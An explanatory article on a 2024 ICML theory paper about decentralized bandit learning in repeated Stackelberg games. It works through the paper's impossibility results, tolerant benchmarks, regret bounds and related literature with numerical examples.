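# Donahue and coauthors on decentralized learning in Stackelberg games

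## What kind of interaction does the paper model?

In *Impact of Decentralized Learning on Player Utilities in Stackelberg Games*, Donahue, Immorlica and colleagues (2024) model two agents with different goals who interact repeatedly. One always moves first, the other responds, and each learns only from its own noisy rewards. They study how well both agents can do, and prove that in the worst case at least one earns less than it would if both knew the rewards from the start, by an average amount per round that does not shrink to zero. Under a more forgiving standard that allows for the other agent's small mistakes, suitable learning rules let both agents close the gap over time, though more slowly than a single agent learning alone.

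The work is purely theoretical, with definitions, theorems and proofs but no experiments. The authors first posted it on 29 February 2024 and presented it that July in Vienna at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), one of the main conferences in the field. They list their names alphabetically, not by contribution. Kate Donahue was then at Cornell University, Meena Jagadeesan at UC Berkeley, and Nicole Immorlica, Brendan Lucier and Aleksandrs Slivkins at Microsoft Research. The Siebel School of Computing and Data Science at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign now lists Donahue as an assistant professor.

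### The game played once

A Stackelberg game has two players, a leader who acts first and a follower who sees that action and then responds. It is named after the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg, who in 1934 analyzed markets in which one firm commits before its rival does. Researchers have since used this structure to study taxation, auctions and security patrols.

Each player has a finite set of actions. When the leader plays a and the follower plays b, the leader's utility is its average reward v1(a,b) and the follower's is its average reward v2(a,b), both between 0 and 1. The two utilities can be related in any way, and the players are misaligned when the same pair of actions gives them different utilities.

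Yu and Chen (2024), in *Decentralized Online Learning in General-Sum Stackelberg Games*, give a small example. The leader's utility comes first in each cell.

| | Follower plays b1 | Follower plays b2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader plays a1** | 0.3, 0.1 | 0.1, 0.05 |
| **Leader plays a2** | 0.2, 1 | 0.3, 0.1 |

Solving the game starts with the follower, which does better with b1 whatever the leader does. It gets 0.1 instead of 0.05 after a1, and 1 instead of 0.1 after a2. A leader who knows this plays a1, which gives it 0.3 instead of the 0.2 it would get from a2. The outcome, a1 and then b1, is the Stackelberg equilibrium, in which the leader picks its best action knowing that the follower will respond with its own best action. The follower's best response b\*(a) is the b that maximizes v2(a,b), and the leader's equilibrium action is the a that maximizes v1(a, b\*(a)). If two responses tie for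 the follower, Donahue and colleagues assume it picks the one that is worse for the leader.

The leader gets 0.3 and the follower gets 0.1. The follower would get 1 if the leader played a2, but it cannot make the leader do so in a single round.

### Learning from noisy rewards

This solution only works if the follower knows its own utilities and the leader can predict the response. Donahue and colleagues drop both assumptions. Their players start out knowing none of the numbers in the table and play the game repeatedly over a horizon of T rounds. Each player chooses its actions with a bandit algorithm, a rule for choosing repeatedly among options when the player sees only a noisy reward for the option it chose. The term comes from "one-armed bandit", slang for a slot machine. A gambler facing several machines with unknown average payouts learns only about the machine they play. They have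 to use some pulls to find out which machine is best, and would like to use the rest on that machine.

Each reward in the model is the true utility plus a Gaussian error with a standard deviation of 1, which is as wide as the whole range of possible utilities. In the table, if the leader plays a1, b1 is worth 0.1 to the follower and b2 is worth 0.05. After 400 tries of each response, the standard error of each average is still 0.05, as large as the difference between the true values, and the follower will rank the two in the wrong order about one time in four. When the follower picks b2 by mistake, it loses 0.05 per round and the leader loses 0.2. The paper's impossibility result depends on this kind of disproportion.

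To measure performance, Donahue and colleagues use regret, the standard yardstick for bandit algorithms. The regret of player i is

R_i(T) = β_i·T − E[r_i(1) + r_i(2) + … + r_i(T)]

Here r_i(t) is the reward that player i receives in round t, E denotes the expected value, and β_i is the benchmark reward per round used to measure the player's performance. Suppose the leader's benchmark is its equilibrium utility of 0.3 and the game lasts 10,000 rounds. The benchmark total is then 3,000, so a leader whose expected total reward is 2,000 has a regret of 1,000, or 0.1 per round.

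Whether a regret of 1,000 is bad depends on how regret grows with the horizon, T. The next table compares regret that grows in proportion to T with regret that grows like the square root of T.

| Rounds T | Linear regret, 0.1·T | Loss per round | Sublinear regret, √T | Loss per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 0.1 | 10 | 0.1 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 0.1 | 100 | 0.01 |
| 1,000,000 | 100,000 | 0.1 | 1,000 | 0.001 |

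The two learners look identical at 100 rounds. By a million rounds, the second has almost reached its benchmark, while the first is still as far below it as at the start. Sublinear regret is therefore the usual minimum requirement for saying that an algorithm learns. A higher benchmark β_i makes sublinear regret harder to achieve. The paper's guarantees cover the worst case. When R_i(T) is written without reference to a particular game, it means the largest regret over all possible utilities for the given sets of actions.

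The benchmark in this definition is a fixed number, so the follower's regret depends on the leader's choices as well as its own. A follower who responds perfectly every time will still build up regret if the leader keeps choosing actions that leave little to gain. Yu and Chen instead compare each response with the best possible response to the action the leader has just taken, so a competent follower has low regret no matter what the leader does. Donahue and colleagues' measure is closer to how satisfied the follower has reason to be with the interaction as a whole.

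### One round of the repeated game

Before play begins, each player settles on an algorithm. Each round then has three steps:

1. The leader's algorithm takes the leader's history of actions and rewards and returns a probability for each action. The leader draws an action accordingly and reveals it.
2. The follower's algorithm takes the revealed action together with the follower's own history, and the follower draws a response in the same way.
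3. Each player receives its own noisy reward. Neither player sees what the other received.

In the example above, the leader might play a1 and the follower b2 in one round, with rewards of −0.6 for the leader and 1.3 for the follower, even though the average rewards for that pair are 0.1 and 0.05. The players record these rewards and go on to the next round.

Donahue and colleagues call this a decentralized Stackelberg game, because no central coordinator chooses the actions or pools the information. They define two versions that differ in what the leader can observe. In the strongly decentralized version, the leader sees its own reward but not the follower's action. In the weakly decentralized version, it sees both, but still not the follower's reward. They motivate the strong version by interpretability, because the two players may act in spaces that are not mutually understandable. For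 example, a chatbot may represent human preferences in a form that its user cannot read. The strong version is harder for the leader, and any algorithm that works there also works in the weak version, where the leader can ignore the extra information. They prove most of their positive results for the strong version and their negative results for both.

In either version, the leader must learn its own rewards, which are fixed but noisy, and how the follower responds to each action, which changes as the follower learns. The table shows how the follower's learning can mislead the leader. If the follower is still experimenting and plays b1 and b2 equally often, the leader averages 0.2 from a1 and 0.25 from a2, and concludes that a2 is better. Once the follower has settled on its best responses, a1 yields 0.3 and a2 yields 0.2. More data from the experimenting period would only have made the leader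 more confident in a2, because the data accurately reflected how the follower played then.

The follower's task is simpler. As Yu and Chen point out, it amounts to a separate bandit problem for each of the leader's actions, since the follower always knows which action it is responding to. But the leader controls how often the follower faces each problem, so if the leader rarely plays a2, the follower will be slow to learn how to respond to a2.

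Donahue and colleagues deliberately leave out players who choose their learning algorithms strategically to influence each other. Yu and Chen give an example in which a follower who knows the leader's rewards gains by deliberately responding to a1 with b2. The leader then averages 0.1 from a1 and 0.2 from a2, so a leader that learns from its rewards moves to a2, and the follower gets 1 per round instead of the 0.1 it would get at equilibrium. Yu and Chen argue that a follower who sees only its own rewards cannot do this and should just give its best response each time. This makes the omission more reasonable for the setting of Donahue and colleagues, although a patient follower might still learn something about the leader's rewards from how the leader's choices change.

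### A chatbot user and a recommender system

The authors give two examples of interactions that they think have this structure. In the first, a chatbot user is the leader and picks a prompt, or a general technique for prompting. The chatbot is the follower and picks a response, or a style of response. The rounds can all fall within a single chat session, which the user may leave and resume later. Over many similar requests, such as for help with writing or technical tasks, the user learns which ways of prompting work, and the chatbot adapts to the user using the session history in its context.

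The utilities can differ for two reasons. A developer may have trained the chatbot to respect social norms, such as avoiding violent language, that conflict with what a particular user wants. The chatbot may also optimize a metric that captures the user's preferences imperfectly, perhaps because the user cannot express them well.

The second example, a recommender system such as those of Netflix or Hulu, reverses the roles. The system leads by offering a slate of items, and the user follows by choosing one. A user with a profile returns many times, so the system learns what to offer while the user discovers their own tastes. Misalignment can arise because the system maximizes engagement, which may diverge from the user's welfare, or because thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons are too coarse to convey what the user thinks of an item. Both examples are illustrations that the authors do not test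 against data from a real product.

### Whose regret counts

Donahue and coauthors judge a pair of algorithms by the larger of the two players' regrets, max(R1(T), R2(T)), and ask for it to be sublinear. A pair meets this standard only if both players approach their benchmarks.

This departs from most earlier research, which tracked only the leader. Yu and Chen also say that many past papers, including those on security games, take the leader's perspective and assume that the leader can look up the follower's best response. They add that more recent studies in which both players learn have mostly dealt with special cases, where the players' rewards always sum to zero or are identical. In both cases you can work out the follower's reward from the leader's, but with arbitrary utilities you have to track both.

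Donahue and coauthors consider both players' utilities mainly because the human can be in either role. The human leads with the chatbot and follows with the recommender, so a theory that protected only leaders would protect people in only one of the two examples. The authors also see reasons to care about the algorithm's utility. A recommender that makes no money may go out of business, and a chatbot may in some cases reflect society's objectives better than its user does.

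Requiring sublinear regret for both players also makes the problem hard. If a central controller chose both actions and only one player's regret mattered, it could treat each pair of actions as a single option and get sublinear regret by running a standard bandit algorithm on that player's rewards.

The objective is limited because it compares each player only with that player's own benchmark, so the player with the larger regret need not be the one with the lower utility. If the benchmarks are the equilibrium utilities, two players who always play a1 and b1 in Yu and Chen's table both have zero regret, even though the follower earns 0.1 per round and would have earned 1 if the leader had played its other action.

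## Why is the Stackelberg outcome out of reach, and what replaces it as the benchmark?

An obvious benchmark for each player is its utility at the Stackelberg equilibrium. Donahue and colleagues prove that for any two learning algorithms and any horizon, there is a game with only two actions per player in which at least one player falls short of this benchmark by a constant amount per round.

### Two games that are hard to tell apart

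Their proof uses two games, here called X and Y, which differ in one number. The leader's utility comes first in each cell, and δ is a small positive number, such as 0.01.

| | Follower plays b1 | Follower plays b2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader plays a1** | 0.6, δ | 0.2, 0 in game X; 0.2, 2δ in game Y |
| **Leader plays a2** | 0.5, 0.6 | 0.4, 0.4 |

In game X, the follower's best response to a1 is b1, which gives it δ instead of 0. The leader therefore picks a1, which gives it 0.6, over a2, which gives it 0.5. The equilibrium benchmarks are 0.6 for the leader and δ for the follower.

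In game Y, the follower's best response to a1 is b2, which gives it 2δ instead of δ. That would leave the leader with 0.2, so the leader picks a2, the follower responds with b1, and the benchmarks are 0.5 for the leader and 0.6 for the follower. When δ is 0.01, changing one of the follower's utilities by 0.02 raises the follower's benchmark from 0.01 to 0.6.

The players can only find out which game they are in by playing a1 and b2 together, because every other cell is the same in both games. Suppose the game lasts 10,000 rounds and they spend 1,000 of them on this pair. The standard error of the follower's average reward is then about 0.03, which is larger than the 0.02 difference between the games, so their best guess will be wrong more than a third of the time. Even if they spent all 10,000 rounds on this pair, they would guess wrong about one time in six, and the leader would have earned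 0.2 per round.

Now suppose the players cannot tell the games apart and so play the same way in both. Let p be the share of rounds in which they play a1 and b1.

- In game X, the leader gets 0.6 in those rounds and at most 0.5 in the others, so it loses at least 0.1·(1 − p) per round against its benchmark.
- In game Y, the follower gets δ in those rounds and at most 0.6 in the others, so it loses at least (0.6 − δ)·p per round.

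Raising p helps the leader in game X but hurts the follower in game Y. When δ is tiny, p = 1/7 minimizes the larger of the two losses, and both are then about 0.086 per round.

That figure comes from the simplifying assumption that play is identical in both games. In reality the data differ slightly, and the algorithms can react to the difference. To allow for this, Donahue and colleagues ask whether a1 and b1 fill more than half of the rounds. If they do not, the leader loses at least 0.05 per round in game X. If they do, the follower loses about 0.3 per round or more in game Y. An algorithm can only avoid both losses by behaving differently in the two games, and a standard inequality from statistics limits how differently it can behave when the data are so similar. The result is

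R1(T) in game X + R2(T) in game Y ≥ 0.025 · T · exp(−2δ²T)

If δ is 1/√T, the last factor is exp(−2) for every horizon, and the right-hand side is about 0.0034·T. At least one of the two regrets is therefore 0.0017·T or more. This bound is much smaller than 0.086·T, partly because the games can be told apart to some extent and partly because the proof uses rough bounds. It still grows in proportion to T, which is enough to prove the theorem.

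Better communication would not solve the problem, because Donahue and coauthors prove the result even for a central planner who chooses both actions and sees both rewards. Such a planner could imitate any two separate algorithms by keeping a record for each player of only what that player would have seen, so two players acting separately cannot succeed if the planner cannot.

The planner could satisfy the leader alone by always playing a1 and b1, or the follower alone by always playing a2 and b1. Satisfying both without knowing which game they are in is hard because their interests are misaligned. After a1, the follower's two responses are almost equally good for the follower but differ by 0.4 for the leader.

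Bai, Jin and colleagues (2021), in *Sample-Efficient Learning of Stackelberg Equilibria in General-Sum Games*, had already found a similar obstacle for the leader alone. They showed that for any algorithm and any number of samples, there is a game with two actions per player in which the algorithm has at least a one-in-three chance of choosing a leader action at least 0.5 worse than the best one. They value each action by what the leader would get if the follower responded perfectly. Donahue and colleagues instead count the rewards the players actually receive, so the follower's mistakes can help the leader. In game Y, for example, a leader who plays a1 gets 0.6 whenever the follower wrongly responds with b1. Because of this, Donahue and colleagues' impossibility result has to involve both players' regrets.

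### The bad game depends on the horizon

The theorem is about the worst case, which changes with T. The worst-case δ is about 0.01 for 10,000 rounds and about 0.001 for a million.

If δ stays at 0.01 while the horizon grows to a million rounds, the players can try a1 and b2 together 100,000 times and still have 900,000 rounds left to use what they learn. The standard error is then about 0.003, and the difference of 0.02 is more than six times as large. The lower bound also becomes negligible, because its last factor falls to exp(−200). The theorem therefore shows that for every horizon there is a game in which the players fail, but not that they fail in the same game at every horizon.

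Bai and colleagues show that a fixed game can be learned if the follower's best response to each leader action beats the next best by a clear margin. Estimating the rewards with an error smaller than that margin is then enough to find a nearly optimal action for the leader. But players who do not know the rewards do not know the margin either, so they cannot tell in advance whether their horizon is long enough.

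This also explains why the theorem is compatible with a more optimistic result. *Calibrated Stackelberg Games* (Haghtalab, Podimata and Yang, 2023) is about a follower that knows its own utilities but does not see the leader's current strategy. The follower forecasts that strategy and gives its best response to the forecast. The forecasts must be calibrated, which roughly means that they match the leader's actual play on average over the rounds in which they lead the follower to a given response. Haghtalab and colleagues prove that a suitable algorithm brings the leader's average utility up to the Stackelberg value as T goes to infinity, and that no algorithm can do better in the limit.

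Haghtalab and colleagues keep the game fixed as T goes to infinity, whereas Donahue and colleagues fix T and then look for the worst game. For finite T, the guarantee of Haghtalab and colleagues is weaker when a smaller range of leader strategies makes the follower choose the response the leader wants, so it gives no single rate for all games. It also covers only the leader's utility, and the follower in their setting does not have to learn its own rewards.

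### A benchmark that allows for small mistakes

The equilibrium benchmarks are too demanding in the worst case, so Donahue and colleagues lower them to allow for mistakes the other player can hardly avoid while learning. They first define the actions a player might reasonably choose if it can err by up to ε.

For the follower, the ε-best-response set after the leader plays a contains every response within ε of the best one:

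B_ε(a) = { b : v2(a,b) ≥ max over b′ of v2(a,b′) − ε }

In both games above, if ε equals δ, the set after a1 contains b1 and b2, because they differ by only δ for the follower. The set after a2 contains only b1, because b2 is worse for the follower by 0.2.

The leader's set is more complicated because what the leader gets from an action depends on the response. The authors first work out how much the leader can secure if the follower may choose any response in its set, including the one that is worst for the leader:

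S_ε = max over a of [ min over b in B_ε(a) of v1(a,b) ]

With ε equal to δ, a1 secures only 0.2 and a2 secures 0.5, so S_ε is 0.5 in both games. The leader's ε-best-response set then contains every action that could do about as well as this if the follower's choice within its set turned out to be favorable:

A_ε = { a : max over b in B_ε(a) of v1(a,b) ≥ S_ε − ε }

Both actions qualify in both games, since a1 could yield 0.6 and a2 yields 0.5. A stricter rule that included only actions that do well even when the follower's choice is unfavorable would exclude a1 from the leader's set in game X, where a1 is the leader's equilibrium action.

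The γ-tolerant benchmarks combine these sets with a penalty:

β1 = the lowest value, over all ε from 0 to γ, of S_ε + ε

β2 = the lowest value, over all ε from 0 to γ, of [ min over a in A_ε of max over b of v2(a,b) ] + ε

The leader's benchmark is what it can secure against a follower who errs by up to ε, plus ε. The follower's benchmark is what it gets by responding perfectly to the least favorable action that the leader might reasonably choose, again plus ε. When ε is 0 and there are no ties, both benchmarks equal the equilibrium utilities. The benchmarks depend only on the game, not on the algorithms the players use.

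The next table shows the result for games X and Y when γ is at least δ and δ is small. The leader's value comes first.

| | Equilibrium benchmarks | γ-tolerant benchmarks | Utilities from always playing a2 and b1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Game X** | 0.6, δ | 0.5 + δ, δ | 0.5, 0.6 |
| **Game Y** | 0.5, 0.6 | 0.5, 3δ | 0.5, 0.6 |

In game X, allowing an error of δ lowers what the leader can secure from 0.6 to 0.5, and the penalty adds δ, so the leader's benchmark is 0.5 + δ. In game Y, allowing the same error adds a1 to the leader's set. The follower can get at most 2δ when the leader plays a1, and the penalty raises the follower's benchmark to 3δ.

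The two games no longer conflict. Players who always choose a2 and b1 meet both benchmarks in game Y, and in game X only the leader falls short, by δ per round. With δ equal to 1/√T, the shortfall over T rounds is √T, which is sublinear. Real players would still need an algorithm that works in every game, and always choosing a2 and b1 does not.

### How much error to allow

The parameter γ is the largest error ε that the benchmarks allow. A smaller γ makes the benchmarks harder to meet because it leaves fewer values of ε that could lower them. In games X and Y, a γ below δ would leave the equilibrium benchmarks unchanged.

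A γ that is too large can make the benchmarks too easy, as the authors show with this game:

| | Follower plays b1 | Follower plays b2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader plays a1** | 0.6, 0.05 | 0.2, 0.1 |
| **Leader plays a2** | 0.5, 0.2 | 0.4, 0.15 |

At equilibrium the leader plays a2 and the follower plays b1, which gives them 0.5 and 0.2. If γ is 0.05, the follower's benchmark falls to 0.15. By the definition above, the leader's benchmark also falls, to 0.45, although the paper's caption gives it as 0.5. The caption also describes γ as "too small", but the text makes clear that it should be "too large". Whichever action the leader plays, the follower's utilities differ by 0.05. Players can detect this difference reliably over a long horizon, so there is little reason to excuse them from doing so.

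The penalty ε also limits the relaxation. Allowing a larger error lowers a player's benchmark only if it reduces the first term by more than the error itself. In game X, an ε of 0.2 would also admit b2 after a2 and reduce what the leader can secure to 0.4, but adding the penalty brings the total back up to 0.6. The leader's benchmark therefore falls only when the follower's small mistakes can hurt the leader more than they hurt the follower. If the two players had identical utilities, an error of ε by the follower would reduce the leader's utility by at most ε, so the leader's benchmark would not fall.

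Donahue and coauthors interpret the penalty as a player's intolerance of the other's mistakes. They also consider penalties of the form c·ε^d, where a larger c or a smaller d describes a less tolerant player.

### Earlier benchmarks of this kind

Bai and colleagues had already proposed measuring the leader against a follower who may choose any response within ε of the best. Their target for the leader is S_ε for one fixed ε, without a penalty or a minimum taken over ε. Their standard for the follower is weaker, requiring only a nearly optimal response to whichever action the algorithm selects for the leader. In game Y, a follower facing a1 would meet that standard with a utility of 2δ. The benchmark of Donahue and colleagues also accounts for the leader's choice and protects the follower from leader actions outside A_ε.

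Bai and colleagues also study a different learning problem, in which the algorithm can test any pair of actions and see both players' rewards. They count the samples it needs to find a good action for the leader, not the rewards lost along the way. With A leader actions and B follower actions, their algorithm needs about A·B/ε² samples, ignoring logarithmic factors, and they prove that no algorithm can do substantially better.

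Gan, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Stackelberg Equilibria*, use a similar worst case over nearly optimal responses, but their leader can commit to a random mixture of actions. The follower knows the probabilities when it responds, but not which action the leader will draw. Under a mild condition on the game, they prove that small errors by the follower reduce the leader's utility only in proportion to the size of the errors. They use this result to improve on Bai and colleagues' learning algorithm.

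Mixing can help the leader in games X and Y. Suppose δ is 0.01 and the leader commits to playing a1 with probability 0.9 and a2 with probability 0.1. Responding with b1 gives the follower 0.069 on average in both games, while b2 gives it 0.04 in game X and 0.058 in game Y. The follower therefore prefers b1 in both games, and the leader gets 0.59 without needing to know which game it is in. The leader cannot do this in the model of Donahue and colleagues, because the follower sees the leader's actual action before responding.

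### Is the benchmark too lenient?

The main objection to the γ-tolerant benchmark is that a player can meet it and still do badly. In game Y, the follower's benchmark falls from 0.6 to 3δ. Suppose δ is 0.01 and the players choose a1 and b1 in all 10,000 rounds. The leader collects 6,000, which is more than its benchmark total of 5,000. The follower collects 100 against a benchmark total of 300, so its regret is only 200. At equilibrium it would have collected 6,000. If δ = 1/√T, this regret is 2√T, which is sublinear, so the outcome meets the benchmark. Always choosing a2 and b1 also meets it, but gives the follower about 60 times as much.

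For games X and Y, it would have been enough to lower the leader's benchmark, since always playing a2 and b1 gives the follower at least its equilibrium utility in both. The reason for lowering the follower's benchmark too is that the leader also makes mistakes. The authors illustrate this with a game that looks as follows when δ is 0.01:

| | Follower plays b1 | Follower plays b2 |
|---|---|---|
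| **Leader plays a1** | 0.51, 0.4 | 0.2, 0 |
| **Leader plays a2** | 0.5, 0.03 | 0.4, 0.02 |

At equilibrium the players choose a1 and b1. If the leader mistakenly plays a2 and the follower responds with b1, the leader loses only 0.01 per round, but the follower loses 0.37. The leader sees only its own rewards, so it cannot tell how much its choice matters to the follower. Under the γ-tolerant benchmark, the leader's value stays at 0.51 and the follower's falls from 0.4 to 0.04.

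Donahue and colleagues defend the relaxation by arguing that, for small ε, a player can hardly tell apart the actions in its set while learning, and its choice among them may be unpredictable. They therefore assume the choice that is worst for the other player. This assumption is reasonable for a guarantee that has to hold in every game, but it makes the benchmark a minimum, so reaching it does not show that the follower does well.

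For a fixed game without ties, a small enough γ removes the benchmark's leniency. In the last example, the follower's benchmark returns to 0.4 once γ falls below 0.01. The paper's guarantees require γ to stay above a certain level, but that level falls toward zero as the horizon grows, so in any such game the players can be held to the equilibrium standard if the horizon is long enough.

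## Which algorithms keep regret low for both players, and how fast?

Donahue and colleagues show that two standard learners can fall short of even the lowered, γ-tolerant benchmarks by a constant amount per round. They then design algorithms for the leader that avoid this shortfall.

### When both players explore at once

One of the simplest bandit algorithms is ExploreThenCommit. It tries every option the same number of times, picks the one with the highest average reward and plays it in all remaining rounds. Suppose the leader runs it on its two actions in the following game, and the follower runs a separate copy for each leader action.

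| | Follower plays b1 | Follower plays b2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader plays a1** | 0.6, 0.4 | 0.2, 0 |
| **Leader plays a2** | 0.5, 0.3 | 0.4, 0.2 |

At equilibrium the players choose a1 and b1, which gives the leader 0.6 and the follower 0.4. The γ-tolerant benchmarks equal these payoffs for every γ. Allowing an error of 0.1 adds a2 to the leader's set, which lowers the first term of the follower's benchmark to 0.3, but the penalty of 0.1 brings the total back to 0.4.

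Now suppose the leader finishes exploring before the follower does. The follower has been alternating between b1 and b2, so the leader has averaged about 0.4 from a1 and 0.45 from a2. The leader therefore commits to a2. The follower later finds that b1 is its better response to a2, and from then on the leader earns 0.5 per round and the follower earns 0.3. Each player earns 0.1 less per round than its benchmark, or about 100,000 less over a million rounds.

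The leader can avoid the wrong choice if noise puts a1 ahead. But Proposition 4.3 in the full version (the conference version is numbered differently) shows that the leader commits to a2 with probability at least 1/4, which is enough to make both players' expected regret linear. The true probability is higher because a2 has the higher expected average. After 10,000 tries of each action, the leader would almost never choose a1. Once it commits to a2, it never switches, because ExploreThenCommit does not use rewards received after the exploration phase.

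### Waiting for the follower

The leader can fix this by waiting until the follower has mostly settled and ignoring the rewards from before then. In the ExploreThenCommitThrowOut algorithm, the leader first plays each action often enough for the follower to finish exploring, then discards those rewards and runs ExploreThenCommit. In the game above, the leader would average about 0.6 from a1 and 0.5 from a2, and would commit to a1.

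Suppose the players explore for E rounds. They may lose a constant amount in each of these rounds, so exploration adds about E to their regret. Their estimates are then off by about 1/√E, which can add another T/√E over the rest of a T-round game. The two amounts are equal when E is T^(2/3). For a million rounds, this means exploring for 10,000 rounds and then losing about 0.01 per round, so each amount is about 10,000. This calculation ignores constants and the number of actions. With A leader actions and B follower actions, Donahue and colleagues prove a bound of order (A·B·log T)^(1/3)·T^(2/3) on both players' regret.

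That result requires the follower to run ExploreThenCommit on a matching schedule. Their main algorithm for the leader, ExploreThenUCB, works with a wider range of followers:

1. The leader plays each of its actions E times, where E is now of order (B·log T)^(1/3)·(T/A)^(2/3).
2. It discards all the rewards from these rounds.
3. In every later round, it gives each action a score. The score is the action's average reward since the discard plus a bonus of 10·√(log T / n), where n is the number of times the leader has played the action since then. Scores cannot exceed 1, and an action with no new data scores 1.
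4. It plays the action with the highest score.

Steps 3 and 4 are a version of the standard upper confidence bound (UCB) method. The bonus favors rarely tried actions and shrinks as data accumulate. The factor of 10 is better suited to the proof than to practice, since with a million rounds the bonus only falls below 0.1 after about 138,000 tries. To set E, the leader also has to know the total number of rounds and how many responses the follower has, even if it never sees those responses.

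The regret bound in Theorem 4.5 requires the follower's errors to become small. The follower may respond to an action in any way until the leader has played it more than E times. After that, every response to it must be within about (A·B·log T / T)^(1/3) of the follower's best, except with a tiny probability. For a million rounds, this margin is roughly 0.01, ignoring constants, logarithms and the number of actions.

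A follower that meets this condition can still switch among nearly optimal responses, so the leader's average reward from an action may drift. The proof therefore relies only on the reward the leader can guarantee whichever of these responses the follower picks. If the follower's remaining error is ε, this reward is S_ε, the first term in the leader's benchmark. One of the leader's actions always yields at least S_ε, so with high probability its score stays at or above S_ε. The leader plays another action only if that action's score is at least as high, so the leader's average reward cannot stay far below S_ε for long.

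This also limits the follower's regret. An action outside the leader's ε-best-response set always yields less than S_ε − ε, so the leader plays it at most about log T / ε² times before its score falls too low to be chosen. In the other rounds, the leader chooses from that set and the follower responds almost perfectly. Both players then fall short of their benchmarks by at most about ε per round on average, provided γ is larger than ε. Their total regret has the same order as before, (A·B·log T)^(1/3)·T^(2/3).

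ExploreThenCommit meets the condition if the follower chooses a suitable exploration length. ActiveArmElimination, which tests responses in phases and drops those that look clearly worse than the best, also meets it. The follower runs a separate copy of either algorithm for each leader action. Donahue and colleagues do not expect UCB to qualify as a follower algorithm, because it limits the follower's total losses but does not guarantee a good response in any particular late round.

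A follower that learns more slowly raises the regret bound for both players. If the follower's error after E tries falls like E^(−1/4) instead of E^(−1/2), the leader has to wait longer and the bound grows like T^(4/5), which is about 63,000 for a million rounds. The bound grows at the same rate if the players are less tolerant and the penalty in their benchmarks is √ε instead of ε.

### Why no algorithms can do better than T^(2/3)

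A single bandit learner can keep its regret to about √T, which is 1,000 over a million rounds, compared with 10,000 for T^(2/3). Theorem 4.6 rules out √T regret for two players measured against the γ-tolerant benchmarks. The proof again uses two games, here called P and Q, that differ in one number.

| | Follower plays b1 | Follower plays b2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader plays a1** | 0.5 + δ, δ | 0, 0 in game P; 0, 2δ in game Q |
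| **Leader plays a2** | 0.5, 3δ | 0.5, 3δ |

In game P, the follower's best response to a1 is b1, so the leader plays a1 and the benchmarks are 0.5 + δ and δ. In game Q, the follower prefers b2 after a1, which would leave the leader with nothing, so the leader plays a2 and the benchmarks are 0.5 and 3δ. Allowing for errors does not lower any of these benchmarks, because the penalty cancels the reduction.

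Players who cannot tell the games apart lose about δ per round in at least one of them. The leader loses δ by playing a2 in game P, and the follower loses 2δ when they play a1 and b1 in game Q. To find out which game they are in, they have to play a1 and b2 about 1/δ² times, because the follower's average reward for that pair differs by only 2δ between the games and the noise is large. The leader loses about 0.5 each time.

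The next table compares this with a single learner who has two options whose average rewards differ by δ. It ignores constants.

| | Single learner | Players in games P and Q |
|---|---|---|
| Trials needed to detect the difference | 1/δ² | 1/δ² |
| Loss per trial | δ | 0.5 |
| Total loss if they do not detect it | δ·T | δ·T |
| Hardest δ for a million rounds | 0.001 | 0.01 |
| Resulting regret | 1,000 | 10,000 |

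The single learner needs precise estimates only of near-optimal options, and trying these adds little regret. In games P and Q, however, the players need a precise estimate of a pair of actions that gives the leader no reward. The bound also applies to a central planner and holds for every γ up to 1.

The lower bound is of order B^(1/3)·T^(2/3), where B is the number of follower actions. The upper bound depends on B and T in the same way, apart from a logarithmic factor in T, but it also contains a factor of A^(1/3), where A is the number of leader actions. With 1,000 leader actions, that factor is 10. Donahue and colleagues leave open which bound is closer to the best achievable regret.

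No later paper appears to have closed this gap, although two have studied related rates. *Learning to Steer Learners in Games* (2025) considers a leader who repeats the same random mixture of actions against a follower whose regret is at most f(T). The leader's regret can then be of order √(T·f(T)). If f(T) is √T, this is T^(3/4), or about 32,000 for a million rounds. *Nearly-Optimal Bandit Learning in Stackelberg Games with Side Information* (Balcan, Bernasconi and colleagues, 2025) reduces the leader's regret from about T^(2/3) to about √T in a different setting. There, the leader faces a sequence of followers who always give their best response, so it does not have to wait for them to learn.

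### Players who agree on which outcomes differ

In the games behind both negative results, the follower is almost indifferent between two outcomes that give the leader very different utilities. Donahue and colleagues measure this disproportion with a Lipschitz constant, L\*. For any two outcomes (pairs of actions), each player has a difference in utility, and the ratio is the larger difference divided by the smaller. L\* is the largest such ratio in the game. It is infinite if two outcomes tie for one player but not for the other. If they tie for both, the ratio counts as 1.

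A small L\* does not mean that the players want the same things, as this game shows:

| | Follower plays b1 | Follower plays b2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader plays a1** | 1, 0 | 0.9, 0.1 |
| **Leader plays a2** | 0.8, 0.2 | 0.7, 0.3 |

The players rank the four outcomes in opposite orders, yet L\* is 1 because every change in one player's utility comes with an equally large change in the other's. A small mistake by the follower therefore affects the leader only slightly.

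When L\* is bounded, the leader can start learning at once. LipschitzUCB scores each action using all the rewards since the first round. Its bonus is larger than ordinary UCB's because it includes a term proportional to L, an upper bound on L\* that the leader must know in advance. The follower's total loss from imperfect responses to an action must be at most of order √(B·n·log T) after n rounds of that action. Its average loss is then about √(B·log T / n), which can shift the leader's average reward by at most L times as much, and the larger bonus covers that shift. ActiveArmElimination and UCB both meet this condition on the follower, but ExploreThenCommit does not, because the follower loses too much during its exploration phase.

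Theorem 5.1 bounds the leader's regret by order L·√(A·B·T·log T) and the follower's by order L²·√(A·B·T·log T). Both bounds hold against the original Stackelberg benchmarks, with no allowance for errors. If L is 2 and the game lasts a million rounds, the bounds are about 2,000 for the leader and 4,000 for the follower, ignoring constants, logarithms and the number of actions.

This is compatible with the impossibility result for those benchmarks. In games X and Y from that proof, the follower's two responses to a1 differ in payoff by δ for the follower and 0.4 for the leader, so L\* is 0.4/δ. When δ = 1/√T, L\* is 0.4·√T and the leader's bound becomes linear in T. The paper's text says L\* is of order 1/√T in these games, but its definition of L\* implies order √T.

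Earlier researchers also assumed some form of alignment. Camara, Hartline and Johnsen (2020), in *Mechanisms for a No-Regret Agent*, study a leader and a follower whose rewards also depend on an unknown state of the world. In their main example, a drug company designs clinical trials to persuade a regulator, and neither knows in advance whether each new drug is good. The states can follow any sequence, even one an adversary chooses. Camara and coauthors assume the follower uses its information consistently, and that the gap between the leader's best and worst cases grows at most in proportion to the follower's error. Game X violates the second assumption, because an error of δ opens a gap of 0.1 however small δ is.

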